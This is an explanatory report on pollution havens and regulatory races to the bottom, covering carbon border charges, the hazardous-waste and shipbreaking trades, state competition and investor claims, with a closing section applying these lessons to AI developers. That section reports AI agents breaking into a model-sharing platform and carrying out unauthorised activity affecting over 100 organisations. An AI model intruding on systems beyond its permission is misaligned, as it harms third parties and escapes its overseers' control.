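Importers can deduct carbon prices paid abroad from the border charge, which gives exporting countries a reason to price carbon themselves. If a mill releases 2.5 tons of carbon dioxide per ton of steel, a domestic carbon price as high as Europe's would let the exporting country collect about €206 per ton of steel in 2034 that would otherwise go to the EU.

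Some governments have acted in line with that incentive. IEEP says the charge set off a worldwide surge in carbon pricing. Türkiye, a large supplier of steel to Europe, has been setting up its own emissions trading system, which Crane (2026), in *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro*, lists among the factors that will determine what Turkish exporters owe. China added steel, cement and aluminium to its national carbon market in 2025. The EU and Britain have agreed to link their systems from 2028, so that companies can use allowances from either system in both, according to the Centre for Aviation's *EU and UK finalise negotiations to link emissions trading systems* (2026).

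The British case is a link between two existing carbon pricing systems. China opened its national market in 2021, before the EU had adopted the charge, and had long planned to expand it. Of the three, Türkiye's system is the best example of a response to the charge, although Türkiye also hoped to join the EU, which would require it to price carbon anyway. A better test would compare countries that sell Europe a lot of steel and cement with similar countries that sell it little, and check whether the first group adopted carbon prices sooner. It would also have to check what those prices cover, because a government that just wanted to keep the revenue could charge only the plants that export to Europe.

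## Trade in hazardous waste and scrapped ships

A steel mill that avoids the $7.50 scrubber saves 1.5 percent of its costs. A company disposing of toxic sludge can save a far larger share by sending it somewhere with weak rules. If safe incineration costs $300 a ton at home, while a contractor abroad charges $40 to dump the sludge in a pit and shipping costs $60, the company saves $200 a ton, or two-thirds of the price. The share is larger because safe disposal is the service being sold, so most of its price is the cost of complying with the rule.

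If pollution havens exist anywhere, they should exist in the waste trade. Companies can export waste without moving a factory, as with the used lead batteries that went to Mexico. They also have less reason to check what they are paying for. A buyer of bad steel finds out when it cracks, but a company that pays a contractor to take its sludge away loses nothing if the contractor dumps it.

### From dumped ash to the Basel Convention

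As disposal grew more expensive in rich countries, brokers looked for cheaper sites abroad. In 1986 the cargo ship *Khian Sea* left Philadelphia with about 14,000 tons of ash from the city's incinerators. Several countries turned it away. The crew left some 4,000 tons on a beach in Haiti after describing the ash as fertiliser, and the rest went into the sea. In 1988 Nigerian officials found thousands of drums of Italian industrial waste in the port town of Koko, on land that a local man had rented out for about $100 a month.

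On 22 March 1989, 105 states and the European Community signed the Basel Convention, a treaty on moving hazardous waste between countries. Blaney and a co-author, in *To Trade or Not to Trade*, note that developing countries had pushed for a total ban on exports to them, while most rich countries wanted to go more slowly. The treaty, which took effect in 1992, instead requires *prior informed consent*:

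1. The exporting country, or the exporter under its supervision, writes to the importing country and to any country on the route, describing the waste and how the receiving plant will dispose of it.
2. The importing country agrees, sets conditions, refuses or asks for more information.
3. The exporting country lets the waste leave only when it has written consent and proof of a contract for environmentally sound disposal.
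4. A document travels with the waste, and each person who takes charge of it signs.
5. The disposal plant confirms that the waste has arrived and, later, that it has finished the job. If it can't finish, the exporter generally has to take the waste back.

Members can also ban imports altogether, and other members must respect the ban. They can't trade hazardous waste with non-members without a separate agreement.

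Critics said the Basel Convention's consent procedure legitimized the trade instead of stopping it. In 1995 members adopted the Ban Amendment, which forbids exports of hazardous waste from the OECD, the European Union and Liechtenstein to all other countries, even for recycling. Members disagreed about how many ratifications it needed, and it came into force only in December 2019. It binds only the countries that have ratified it. Since 2021 the consent procedure has also covered most mixed or dirty plastic waste, though not clean, sorted plastic bound for recycling. Since January 2025 it has covered all electronic waste, whether hazardous or not.

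Exporters can still avoid the procedure by calling waste something else. A second-hand computer that works counts as a product, not waste, so a dealer can fill a container with broken computers, label them for reuse and put a few working ones by the door. Customs officers open only a small share of containers, and the job of catching the dealer often falls to officials in the country least able to pay for inspections.

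The United States signed the Basel Convention in 1990 but has never ratified it. An American company that ships dirty plastic to Malaysia may break no American law, even though the importer breaks Malaysian law. Separate agreements let the United States trade hazardous waste with other OECD members. Mexico is an OECD member, so the Ban Amendment wouldn't stop the trade in used batteries with Mexico even if the United States joined.

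### Whether waste flows to weak rules

Derek Kellenberg's *Trading Wastes* (2012) used data on waste shipments between 92 countries and an index of how strict each country's rules were. It found that a country imported more waste when its rules weakened relative to a trading partner's, and that the difference in rules was important for some pairs of countries. This supports the pollution haven effect but does not show that most waste goes to havens.

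Most traded waste moves between rich countries. Kellenberg and Levinson (2013), in *Waste of Effort?*, counted 2.2 billion tons of waste shipped among 124 countries between 1988 and 2008. About 60 percent went from one rich country to another, and 21 percent went from rich countries to poorer ones. Rich countries here are those whose exports the Ban Amendment restricts. Scrap iron and steel made up one of the largest shares by weight. Buyers want scrap iron for its metal, so the trade depends on where the mills are as well as on the rules.

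Kellenberg and Levinson then tested whether the treaty had reduced the trade. Shipments from rich members to poorer members stayed flat while those involving non-members grew about fivefold. This difference does not by itself show that the treaty worked, because the biggest traders joined first. Countries that joined in 1992 exported an average of 1.5 million tons a year over the whole period, and those that joined in 2000 exported 390,000. As smaller traders joined, the average shipment between members would have fallen even if no country traded less.

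To avoid this error, they compared waste shipments between each pair of countries before and after one of them joined, and controlled for anything else that changed in either country in a given year. With looser statistical controls, rich countries that had ratified the ban seemed to send a third less waste to poorer ones. With the full controls, the estimate shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. The waste also didn't seem to reach poorer countries through rich ones that hadn't ratified.

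The exception was a narrower group of 20 highly toxic kinds of waste. When a poorer country ratified the ban, its imports of these from rich countries fell by 44 percent. Kellenberg and Levinson point out that a country could close its own border to this waste without a treaty, so it isn't clear why it needed one.

The study's customs data don't separate hazardous waste from harmless waste, so a crushed car counts the same whether or not someone drained its oil. The data also end in 2008, eleven years before the ban came into force, so the study covers the ban only in countries that had adopted it early, mostly through their own laws. The study is good evidence that ratifying the treaty changed little in those years, but it is weak evidence about the ban since 2019 or the newer rules on plastic.

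### After China stopped taking plastic

China imported more than half of the world's traded plastic waste for two decades until 2017, according to *Will you take my (s)crap?* (Chunsuttiwat and Coxhead, 2023). The waste gave factories cheap raw material, but washing and melting it polluted the local air and water. In 2018 China banned imports of consumer plastic waste. Zhang cites research showing that air quality then improved significantly in the Chinese cities that had handled imported waste.

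Exporters turned to Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Turkey, among others. But Thakur, an economist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, found that low-income countries other than China also cut their waste imports substantially. By a rough calculation, the cuts had saved them between $83 million and $375 million in environmental and other external costs by 2020, about a fifth of what China saved. Under the simplest version of the haven argument, the waste would instead have moved to wherever the rules were now weakest, with little net change for poor countries. Total imports cover many kinds of waste and many countries, so they could fall while plastic piled up in a few Malaysian towns.

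The new destinations also had some bargaining power. Wellhausen (2023), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, argues that when a kind of waste has only a few buyers left, those countries can raise tariffs on it and still get as much as their own recyclers need. Thailand went further and banned plastic waste imports from the start of 2025, and that July Malaysia stopped accepting them from countries outside the Basel Convention, including the United States. A 2024 EU law bans plastic waste exports to countries outside the OECD from November 2026. By the early 2020s the Netherlands, Germany and Turkey were among the largest importers.

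### The last voyage of the *Maran Centaurus*

A ship at the end of its life contains thousands of tons of steel along with asbestos, oil and other toxic materials. Unlike a contractor who is paid to take sludge, a shipbreaking yard pays for the ship, and a yard that spends less on safety and containment can offer a higher price.

The sale of the Greek-flagged oil tanker *Maran Centaurus* is unusually well documented because a shipbreaking worker's widow sued over his death. The Maritime Executive's *Shipbreaking Worker's Widow Brings Case Against UK Shipowner* (2020) sets out her allegations. In August 2017 the owner's group sold the ship to a company registered on the Caribbean island of Nevis. The payment, about $16 million, came from a different firm, Wirana Shipping, which is a cash buyer, a dealer that buys old ships outright and resells them to breaking yards. The new owner renamed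 the tanker *Ekta*, moved it to the flag of Palau, a small Pacific state, and hired a new crew. On 30 September the crew ran it aground on a beach at Chattogram in Bangladesh, where workers began to cut it up. One of them, Khalil Mollah, fell to his death the following year at the age of 32.

His widow, Hamida Begum, argued that the former owner's group must have known where the ship was going, partly because the price was more than Chinese and Turkish yards generally paid. Tug Technology & Business' *UK High Court* gives it as $404 a ton. Maran (UK), the company she sued, answered that hardly any tankers went to those yards. The High Court judge rejected this defence, saying that a dangerous practice isn't reasonable just because almost everyone follows it. He let the case go toward trial, and the Court of Appeal agreed. According to Al Jazeera's *Bangladesh shipbreaker’s widow pursues test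 case on worker safety*, Maran (UK) stressed that the appeal dealt only with points of law on assumed facts. Neither ruling found the company responsible for the death.

Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh* (2024) describes such arrangements as common. Cash buyers shield the original owner from blame, and the three main buyers sell almost exclusively to South Asian yards.

### Where ships go, and what yards pay

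The NGO Shipbreaking Platform, which campaigns against breaking ships on beaches, counted 321 ships dismantled worldwide in 2025 (*Platform publishes list of ships dismantled worldwide in 2025*, 2026). Of these, 214 went to Bangladesh, India and Pakistan, making up 85 percent of the tonnage. Another 49 went to Turkey and 14 to yards in the European Union, according to The Maritime Executive's *NGO Shipbreaking Platform Reports on 2025 and Calls for More Regulation*. At least 11 workers died in the South Asian yards that year and 62 were injured.

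Scrapping is low by the industry's standards because high freight rates have kept old ships at sea. SeaNews' *Рынок утилизации судов на спаде* (2026) reports that owners sold only 273 ships for scrap in the first nine months of 2026. Ships at least 20 years old make up 20 percent of the world fleet, up from 12 percent in 2021, so the yards will probably be much busier in the coming years.

Yards quote prices per ton of the empty ship's weight. The table uses recent tanker quotations from Blueconomy's *Demolizione navi in Asia meridionale*, except for Turkey, which has a general figure. The *Maran Centaurus* weighed roughly 40,000 tons, so its price of $404 a ton came to about $16 million.

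| Country | Price per ton | Price of a 40,000-ton tanker |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | $510 | $20.4 million |
| Pakistan | $490 | $19.6 million |
| India | $445 | $17.8 million |
| Turkey | about $300 | about $12 million |

An owner who chooses Turkey over Bangladesh gives up about $8.4 million. Weak rules explain only part of the gap, because Bangladeshi wages are also low and local steelmakers want the scrap. One Bangladeshi cutter who spoke to Human Rights Watch in 2022 earned less than $1.50 an hour. As with Mexican factories in the 1990s, low wages and weak enforcement occur together, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects on price.

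### A rule that sails away

Since the end of 2018, EU law has required large ships that fly a member state's flag to be scrapped at a yard on an approved list, which currently has 41 yards in Europe, Turkey and the United States. A ship's flag is the country where its owner has registered it, and the owner can usually change it quickly and cheaply. In Bradford's account, European standards spread only when they apply to something that can't move away, such as consumers. A rule based on a ship's flag doesn't meet that condition.

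The gas carrier *Seapeak Asia* switched from the Spanish flag to that of the Bahamas in September 2025, then to that of St Kitts and Nevis in December, and ended up on a beach in Bangladesh. The Platform thinks the changes were meant to evade the EU rule. PortNews' *European Parliament votes to keep two Indian shipbreaking yards off EU list* cites a study by the Platform and another campaign group, which found that yards in the EU recycled only 5 percent of the tonnage of EU ships between 2019 and 2025.

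The Basel Convention should close some of this gap, since an old ship on its way to a breaker is hazardous waste whatever its flag. But an owner can say in port that the ship is still trading and then announce the sale at sea, so no government receives a request to export waste. Since June 2025, according to S&P Global, the United Arab Emirates has applied its law to foreign ships if the owner decides to scrap them while they are in its waters. That removes the advantage of changing flags, but officials have to prove that the ship was there when the owner made the decision.

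### What the Hong Kong Convention has changed

The Hong Kong Convention, the first binding worldwide set of rules on ship recycling, came into force on 26 June 2025. It requires each ship to carry an inventory of its hazardous materials and each yard to write a plan for dismantling each ship it takes in. Governments must check that yards comply. The convention allows beaching and, unlike the Basel ban, allows rich countries to send ships to poor ones.

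Shipbreaking yards have quickly obtained certificates under the Hong Kong Convention. By August 2026, 23 of Bangladesh's 31 yards had them, according to The Maritime Executive's *Nine Killed in Toxic Gas Accident at HKC-Certified Shipbreaking Yard*. India has made compliance with the convention a condition of a subsidy it launched in June 2026, which gives owners who scrap ships there credit toward new Indian-built ones.

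The evidence points to poor safety. On 14 August 2026, workers at Ferdous Steel, a certified yard in Chattogram, cut into a ballast tank on the gas carrier *Rasi* and released hydrogen sulphide. Two collapsed and died, as did seven others who tried to rescue them, according to Baird Maritime's *Toxic leak leaves nine dead at Bangladesh shipbreaking yard*. Inspectors had certified the ship as free of gas before work began a year earlier. A month before the deaths, the government had taken legal action against the yard for repeated safety failures.

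The Bangladeshi newspaper *The Daily Star* counted 84 accidents and 15 deaths at the country's yards after the convention took effect. Without a matching count for earlier years, these figures can't show whether the yards have become safer or more dangerous, but they do show that a certificate doesn't guarantee safe work. In an earlier example, Human Rights Watch found that some of 21 leaked certificates on hazardous materials aboard ships entering Bangladesh had identical wording.

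### Whether poor countries gain from the trade

In December 1991 Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, signed an internal memo on whether the Bank should encourage more dirty industries to move to poor countries. It gave three reasons for doing so. First, illness and early death cost less in lost earnings where wages are low. Second, the first units of pollution probably do less harm than later ones, so places with clean air can take some with little damage. Third, people want a clean environment more as they grow richer. The memo's example was that a slight rise in the risk of a cancer of old age matters less where many children die before they are five. It called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable". After the memo leaked in 1992, Summers said it had been meant ironically.

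The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, seriously defends a milder version of the argument. *Trashing Free Trade* argues that waste controls cut poor countries off from useful materials and from the growth that pays for environmental protection. The institute's *Earth Day Tragedy* cites Indian firms that made fertiliser ingredients from imported zinc ash and lost their supplies as the Basel ban approached. Bangladesh's shipbreaking yards also provide jobs and steel, and closing them wouldn't by itself give the workers safer jobs.

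One reply is that lost earnings are a bad measure of harm. By that measure, a Bangladeshi's death matters less than an American's because the Bangladeshi was paid less. Poor people may accept dangerous work for low pay because they need the money, but that doesn't mean they suffer less when they are hurt.

Another reply is that trade benefits both sides when the people who bear the harm agree to it and get something in return. Prior informed consent requires a government's agreement, but that government may not represent the people living beside the dump. The cutters on the *Rasi* didn't know about the gas, and one of the nine who died was 17. Each family is to receive about $8,000, or $72,000 in total. The price gap between Bangladesh and Turkey on one large tanker is more than a hundred times the combined payment.

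Much of that gap goes to the shipowner. Yards bid against one another for ships, so when weak rules lower every yard's costs, competition pushes up the price they pay. In Oates's model of towns, free permission to pollute similarly acts as a subsidy to investors who could put their money anywhere.

Under Copeland and Taylor's condition for gains from trade, a country that charges for the full harm of the waste it accepts keeps the whole gain, and the memo's logic then holds. Zinc ash could meet that condition, because it is still worth something to its buyer after the cost of safe handling. Sludge can't if it is shipped only because the receiving country doesn't make anyone treat it properly. Kellenberg and Levinson accept that a country unable to enforce good rules at home may be better off refusing the waste, but they call that a second-best policy.

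The same disagreement now divides trade unions. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed adding two Indian beaching yards to its approved list, after inspections found that they met EU requirements. *Fair recognition for progress in Indian yards* (2026), from the global union federation IndustriALL, backs the proposal. IndustriALL's European counterpart signed an open letter against it, along with steel companies, environmental groups and European recyclers, who would lose business to the Indian yards. On 25 November the European Parliament objected to the proposal by 377 votes to 214. The Commission can still keep, change or withdraw it.

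## Whether governments weaken rules to keep industry

A government that fears losing industry can weaken its rules even if no factory would have moved. Researchers therefore test for a race to the bottom by studying how governments respond to one another.

### How economists look for a response

The usual test asks whether a state changes its rules when its competitors change theirs. Economists call this strategic interaction, and they estimate an equation such as

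$$s_{it} = \rho\,n_{it} + b\,x_{it} + c_i + d_t + e_{it}$$

Here $s_{it}$ is the stringency of state $i$'s rules in year $t$, and $n_{it}$ is the average stringency of the states it competes with, often its neighbours. The term $x_{it}$ covers the state's own circumstances, such as income. As in Levinson and Taylor's equation, $c_i$ accounts for the state's fixed traits and $d_t$ for changes that affect every state in the same year.

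If $\rho$ is 0.5, a state changes its rules in the same direction as its competitors, but half as much. A positive $\rho$ therefore shows that states follow one another, but not whether standards are rising or falling.

The value of $\rho$ doesn't show why states follow one another, either. *Environmental Federalism* (Millimet 2014), a survey of the American evidence, gives three possible reasons, all of which can produce the same $\rho$. States may be competing for industry. Pollution may drift across the border, so that one state's rules change the benefit of its neighbour's rules. Or voters may judge their governor by what neighbouring states do, which economists call yardstick competition.

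To tell whether competition weakens or tightens rules, researchers estimate a state's responses to stricter and laxer competitors separately. In a race to the bottom, a state with stricter rules than its rivals should relax them, while a state with laxer rules should leave them unchanged. That pattern would not prove that people end up worse off, because the stricter state's rules may have been too strict to begin with. Levinson's test for harm is whether competition makes rules laxer than a government acting for the whole country would choose, and nobody has measured that directly.

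### Whom American states follow

Three studies of American states tested whether competition pushes environmental regulation down or up, and they reached three different conclusions. Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet used plants' spending on pollution control. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, examined state enforcement at surface mines. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, used inspections and penalties under the main federal pollution laws.

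| | Measure of stringency | Years | Competitors that states followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fredriksson and Millimet | Spending on pollution control, adjusted for each state's mix of industries | 1977 to 1994, except 1987 | Stricter ones |
| Woods | Violations and shutdown orders per mine in 23 states | 1987 to 1999 | Laxer ones |
| Konisky | Inspections and penalties under federal air, water and waste laws | 1985 to 2000 | Both |

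Fredriksson and Millimet found that states responded to their immediate neighbours within two years and to more distant states within five. States seemed to respond only when stricter neighbours tightened their rules further, which looks more like a race to the top. In a separate study of the California effect, they found that California had at most a minor influence beyond that of any other state.

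Woods found that states that had enforced mining rules more strictly than their competitors eased off, while laxer states did not catch up, as a race to the bottom predicts. Part of the easing could be chance, since a year with unusually many violations tends to be followed by one with fewer. But chance should also have moved the lax states up toward the average, and Woods found no significant sign of that.

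The choice of measure may explain some of the disagreement. Plants that have already bought scrubbers may keep running them after a state relaxes its rules, so spending can be slow to change, whereas a mine inspector can write fewer violations right away. This difference would fit the prediction that governments weaken inspections before statutes. But the choice of measure doesn't explain Konisky's results, because he also used enforcement and found states moving both ways.

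Konisky estimated that when a state's competitors changed their enforcement by 10 percent, the state changed its own by 5 to 15 percent in the same direction. The top of that range can't come only from states responding to one another, because the changes would keep growing. A 10 percent increase in one state would lead to a 15 percent increase in another, then 22.5 percent in the first, and so on. Some of the measured response probably comes from changes that affected many states at once, such as a shift in federal priorities.

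If states followed each other on environmental regulation mainly to compete for industry, the states with the most to lose should respond most. Konisky (2007), in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition*, tested this by comparing states by the size of their economies, their rate of growth, and how mobile and how polluting their industries were. He found modest evidence that states with smaller economies responded more. The other three traits made little difference, and in several cases only the states that should have been least vulnerable responded. These results are one of the better reasons to doubt that states follow each other mainly to keep factories.

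Studies of one policy at a time can miss competition that moves between policies. In *Chasing the Smokestack*, Fredriksson, List and Millimet examined pollution rules, taxes and public spending together for 1977 to 1994. When neighbouring states spent more, a state tended to lower its own pollution standards. A study of how states' pollution rules respond to each other would have found at most part of this competition. Revesz's argument that a federal floor shifts competition to other policies relies on this kind of link, but here the shift ran from spending to pollution rules.

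### States that stay at the federal minimum

People who fear a race to the bottom expect most states to adopt only the federal minimum where one exists. In a 1998 survey by the political scientist Matthew Potoski, 11 of 38 states had set an air quality standard stricter than the federal one for at least one pollutant, and eight had set stricter rules for new plants. Potoski saw no evidence of a race to the bottom in these results. Oates thought almost no state had gone meaningfully beyond the federal standards, but he attributed this to the standards already being very strict.

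Some states forbid their environmental agencies to regulate emissions more strictly than federal law requires. In *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, Woods (2021) found that competition between states for business helped these laws spread. This is stronger evidence of a race than a drop in mine inspections, because a legislature that passes such a law has openly chosen to limit its agency. These laws also make it harder to interpret evidence from states whose standards only match the federal minimum, since an agency bound by such a law can't raise its standards even if the public wants it to.

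### What states did with more freedom

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration gave states more control over environmental policy. If federal control had been the only thing preventing a race to the bottom, pollution should have worsened.

John List and Shelby Gerking compared states' emissions and spending on pollution control before and after Reagan gave states more control over environmental policy. Spending rose in some industries, including chemicals, and fell in others. They found no evidence that emissions of sulphur dioxide or nitrogen oxides got worse, and some evidence that sulphur dioxide fell. Millimet later used the same data but allowed the effects of factors such as income to vary over time. He found that pollution control spending was higher after the change, and that emissions had little clear connection with the change. Two other economists searched national emissions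 data for 1940 to 1998 without assuming when the trend changed. They found that it turned in the late 1960s and 1970s, and did not turn again under Reagan.

This rules out a sudden collapse, but it is a weak test of what states would do if the federal government left standards to them, because the Reagan administration gave states more freedom mostly by cutting federal grants and changing administrative procedures, and the national air standards remained in force. Levinson also found little change after 1981 in how strongly states responded to one another.

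He found a clearer response in taxes on hazardous waste disposal. Until 1992 a state could charge more for waste from other states, which let it discourage that waste without raising the tax on its own firms. That year the Supreme Court prohibited the higher charge. A state with a low tax then risked attracting its neighbours' waste, and states began to follow one another's tax rates much more closely. Because states wanted to keep waste out, like the towns that refuse a dump, this competition could push taxes up.

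The cross-country evidence is thinner. *The Environment and Globalization*, a survey of the research, found little statistical evidence that openness to trade undermines national environmental rules. A study of 139 countries and 110 environmental treaties found that when other countries' participation rose by 10 percent, a country's own rose by about 1.5 percent, mostly in response to OECD members. Ratifying a treaty is easier than enforcing it, so this finding is weak evidence of how strictly those countries regulate their factories.

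### Lenient officials near a border

Enforcement can also vary within a single jurisdiction. In 2001 China's central government ordered provinces to cut water pollution. Hongbin Cai, Yuyu Chen and Qing Gong compared counties along major rivers and found that water-polluting activity rose by up to 20 percent more in the last county before a river left a province than in otherwise similar counties. Officials in those downstream counties also collected pollution fees less strictly. In the United States, plants near state lines also break Clean Air Act rules more often than other plants.

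These officials seem to have been sending pollution to their neighbours, which can happen without any competition for industry. But the Chinese result shows that a province can be more lenient with some plants while its written rules stay the same everywhere.

### What regulators say

In 1996 Engel surveyed 80 state environmental regulators. Regulators in many states were somewhat concerned that industry might move away or build elsewhere, and in most states this concern affected policy in some way. They also agreed strongly that their standards should be about as strict as those of neighbouring states.

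For *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument*, Konisky surveyed a larger group of career managers in 2005, and about a third of the 1,459 he wrote to replied. More than 60 percent said other states' actions influenced their own state, though only a little over 10 percent called the influence significant. More than 70 percent thought environmental rules were fairly or very important to where firms locate. Respondents ranked the rules below transport, labour, taxes, customers and raw materials, much as economists do.

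Nearly 60 percent of the managers said that concern about industry had played a fairly or very important part in discouraging a stricter standard. Just over 25 percent said it had played such a part in allowing more pollution. Competition may therefore do more to stop governments from tightening rules than to make them loosen existing ones. Most of the statistical tests compare rules that exist, so they can easily miss stricter rules that were never adopted.

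The survey evidence that officials worry about relocation is stronger than the evidence that firms relocate. Officials may not know the research, but Engel thought it more plausible that they respond to political pressure to accommodate industry. A plant closure that the evening news blames on a regulation does a governor serious political damage, even if the plant would have closed anyway. Millimet thinks yardstick competition may explain more of the pattern than competition for factories.

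### When an empty threat works

The political scientist Kathryn Harrison, whose argument Konisky uses, expects a firm's threat to move to work best when it is credible, the firm matters to the state, and politicians would lose little by weakening the rule. The firm usually knows best whether its threat is credible.

Suppose a state has 30 mills, each making a million tons of steel a year. As in the earlier example, a mill is worth $40.5 million a year to the state with the scrubber rule and $30 million without it. Ten mills could move across the river for $5 a ton, less than the $7.50 the scrubber costs. Moving would cost the other twenty far more than $7.50 a ton. The owners of all thirty say they will leave unless the state repeals the rule.

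| What the state does | Mills that stay | Yearly value to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the rule for everyone | 20 | $810 million |
| Repeals the rule for everyone | 30 | $900 million |
| Repeals the rule only for mills that could move | 30 | $1,110 million |
| Keeps the rule and pays every mill $2.50 a ton | 30 | $1,140 million |

The state can't tell which mills could move, so it can't choose the third option. If it can only keep the rule or repeal it, repeal is better whenever more than about 26 percent of the mills would leave, and here a third would. Under repeal, each mill that would have stayed anyway saves $7.5 million a year, while its neighbours suffer $18 million of additional harm from soot.

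The payment is better than repeal because it keeps the scrubbers running. It lowers the cost of staying to $5 a ton, the same as the cost of moving, so ten mills no longer have a reason to leave. The state wastes $50 million on the other twenty but is still $240 million better off than under repeal. A politician may still prefer repeal, because only the subsidy appears in the budget.

The state's decision to give in or hold firm also depends on whether it expects more threats. Once it has given in on scrubbers, mills have good reason to threaten to leave over the next rule, and the state will know no more about the mills than it did before.

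### A forecast of 852,100 jobs

Industry groups often publish estimates of how many jobs a rule will eliminate. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed a tighter limit on fine particles in the air, the National Association of Manufacturers' *New EPA Regulations Threaten at Least 852,100 Jobs* estimated that between 852,100 and 973,900 existing jobs were at risk. The consultancy Oxford Economics produced the figures.

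The forecast counts jobs exposed to the rule and does not predict how many would disappear. Of these, 311,600 are manufacturing jobs tied to the exposed production, and the rest, at least 540,500, depend on those manufacturers' spending on suppliers. If the new limit had cut the 311,600 manufacturing jobs by the 4.9 percent Greenstone found for ozone designations, about 15,000 would have been lost over five years relative to other counties. At the 16.3 percent he found for carbon monoxide, the loss would have been about 51,000. Some of those jobs would probably have reappeared elsewhere in the country. Curtis's results for the later ozone standard would imply almost no loss after ten years.

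The fine-particle forecast was never properly tested. The EPA adopted the tighter limit in February 2024, but in November 2025, under a new administration and before it had listed any county as failing the limit, it asked a federal appeals court to strike the limit down. Such forecasts are often hard to test, because if a government acts on the warning, nobody finds out whether the warning was right.

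### Claims by foreign investors

A company that can't credibly threaten to leave may still be able to threaten legal action. Many investment treaties let a foreign company bring a claim against a government before an arbitration tribunal, which can order compensation but generally can't strike down a law. Critics say the prospect of such claims causes *regulatory chill*, in which governments delay, weaken or never propose rules because they fear lost investment or legal claims.

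In 1997 Canada banned importing the manganese fuel additive MMT or trading it between provinces. Carmakers said it damaged the equipment that monitors exhaust. Its American manufacturer, Ethyl, claimed $251 million under the North American Free Trade Agreement. In 1998 Canada lifted the ban and paid Ethyl about $13 million. The payment was about 5 percent of the claim, so settling made financial sense even if the government thought it would probably win. But a panel under Canada's internal trade agreement had ruled against the ban a month earlier, after Alberta complained, so Ethyl's claim may have hastened a repeal that was already likely.

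The Swedish energy company Vattenfall was building a coal power station on the Elbe in Hamburg when the city limited how much river water it could use for cooling. In 2009 Vattenfall brought a treaty claim against Germany for about €1.4 billion, and the settlement gave it a new permit with looser conditions. This case is closer to what critics describe, since a specific environmental condition was loosened after a specific claim. But Vattenfall was also challenging the permit in a German court, so the treaty was not its only source of pressure.

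Australia required cigarettes to be sold in plain packets from December 2012. Philip Morris challenged the law under a treaty between Australia and Hong Kong, but Australia kept it. The tribunal rejected the claim in December 2015, after finding that the company had restructured its ownership to use the treaty. New Zealand announced in 2013 that it would also introduce plain packaging, but would wait for the outcome of the legal challenges to Australia's law. Its parliament did not pass the law until September 2016, so smokers in New Zealand went on buying branded packets for several years, partly because of the claim against Australia.

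New Zealand is the clearest of these cases because the government announced both the policy and the reason for the delay. But the same threat did not stop Britain and Ireland from approving plain packaging in March 2015, while the Australian claim was still pending. These are also famous cases, chosen because something happened, so they show that a claim can delay or weaken a rule but not how often this happens.

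### Rules that nobody proposes

Regulatory chill is hardest to measure when an official considers a rule and then drops it. The rule never appears in a register of laws, and the official may have dropped it because it was a bad idea. Counting legal claims against governments doesn't help either, because a company whose threat succeeds may never file one.

A ministry's files might still contain evidence that fear of claims stopped a rule, such as a finished draft followed by legal advice about compensation and a decision to stop. Researchers could also compare countries with similar politics and pollution, only some of which have treaties that expose them to claims. If the exposed countries adopted a given rule later, and caught up once their treaties lapsed or a test case failed, fear of claims would be a plausible cause of the delay. New Zealand followed roughly that sequence, but one country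 is not enough to rule out other reasons for the delay.

Surveys such as Konisky's help because officials answer questions about the decision to hold back a stricter standard. Their answers can't show whether the standard would have passed, and an official may find it easier to blame industry than to admit that the proposal was weak.

### Competitiveness and the rollbacks of 2025 and 2026

Governments on both sides of the Atlantic have recently loosened or delayed environmental rules and said they were protecting industry. In April 2025 President Trump gave dozens of American coal power plants two more years to meet tighter limits on mercury and other toxic emissions, citing jobs and grid reliability. In July he gave similar exemptions to some chemical makers. In December the European Commission proposed requiring a 90 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions from new cars sold from 2035,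 instead of 100 percent, and in July 2026 it proposed keeping free carbon allowances until 2038.

The risk of relocation varies widely among these cases. American power plants sell almost entirely to American customers, so a mercury limit could close some of them but is very unlikely to move them to Mexico. The European car target is a product rule, so it gives carmakers no reason to move their factories, though they can still lose sales to rivals that are better at making electric cars. The exemptions for chemical makers and the free allowances respond to a risk that is at least partly real, given the earlier evidence on chemicals and steel.

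These decisions would amount to a race to the bottom only if governments were also responding to one another. The timing alone doesn't show that Europe loosened its rules because the United States did. Germany, for instance, forced an exception for synthetic-fuel cars into the 2035 target in March 2023, almost two years before Trump returned to office.

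## What the evidence implies for competing AI developers

Suppose a company spends three months testing a new AI model to make sure it won't help hackers break into hospitals. The company pays for the tests, but most of the benefit goes to hospitals and patients, who pay it nothing. Safety is partly an unpriced good, like the clean air downwind of a steel mill. A rival that skips the tests can launch three months earlier, so a developer may fall behind if it is the only one testing. A state that requires the tests may likewise lose developers to states that don't.

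AI developers have some incentive to make their systems safe, because customers want systems that work and companies want to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that these incentives are weaker in AI than in most industries. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and its developers may misjudge it too. Much of the harm can fall on people who never bought the product, and a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

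OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a recent example. In July 2026 its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Such intrusions can affect organisations that buy nothing from OpenAI.

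### Five measures

In the pollution cases, five things mostly decided how hard competition bore on a strict rule. The table applies them to AI.

| | Polluting industry | AI development | Pressure on AI compared with pollution | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the rule relative to the margin | Usually a few percent of sales at most, but a third of costs for steel at Europe's full carbon price | Testing, delay and products never sold | Probably greater, because of the delay | Weak, mostly argument |
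| Ease of moving | Hard for steel mills, easy for scrap and ships | Fairly easy for companies, easier for customers | Greater | Weak, mostly argument |
| Who bears the harm | Neighbours for soot, everyone for carbon | Customers, outsiders and, in the worst case, everyone | Greater for the worst harms | Firm for harm to outsiders, speculative for catastrophe |
| Whether rules can attach at the point of sale | Yes for cars, only with a border charge for steel | Yes for how a product behaves, no for accidents in training | Smaller for products, greater for training | Moderate |
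| How fast an early lead compounds | Slowly | Perhaps fast | Greater, if leads do compound | Weak, and disputed |

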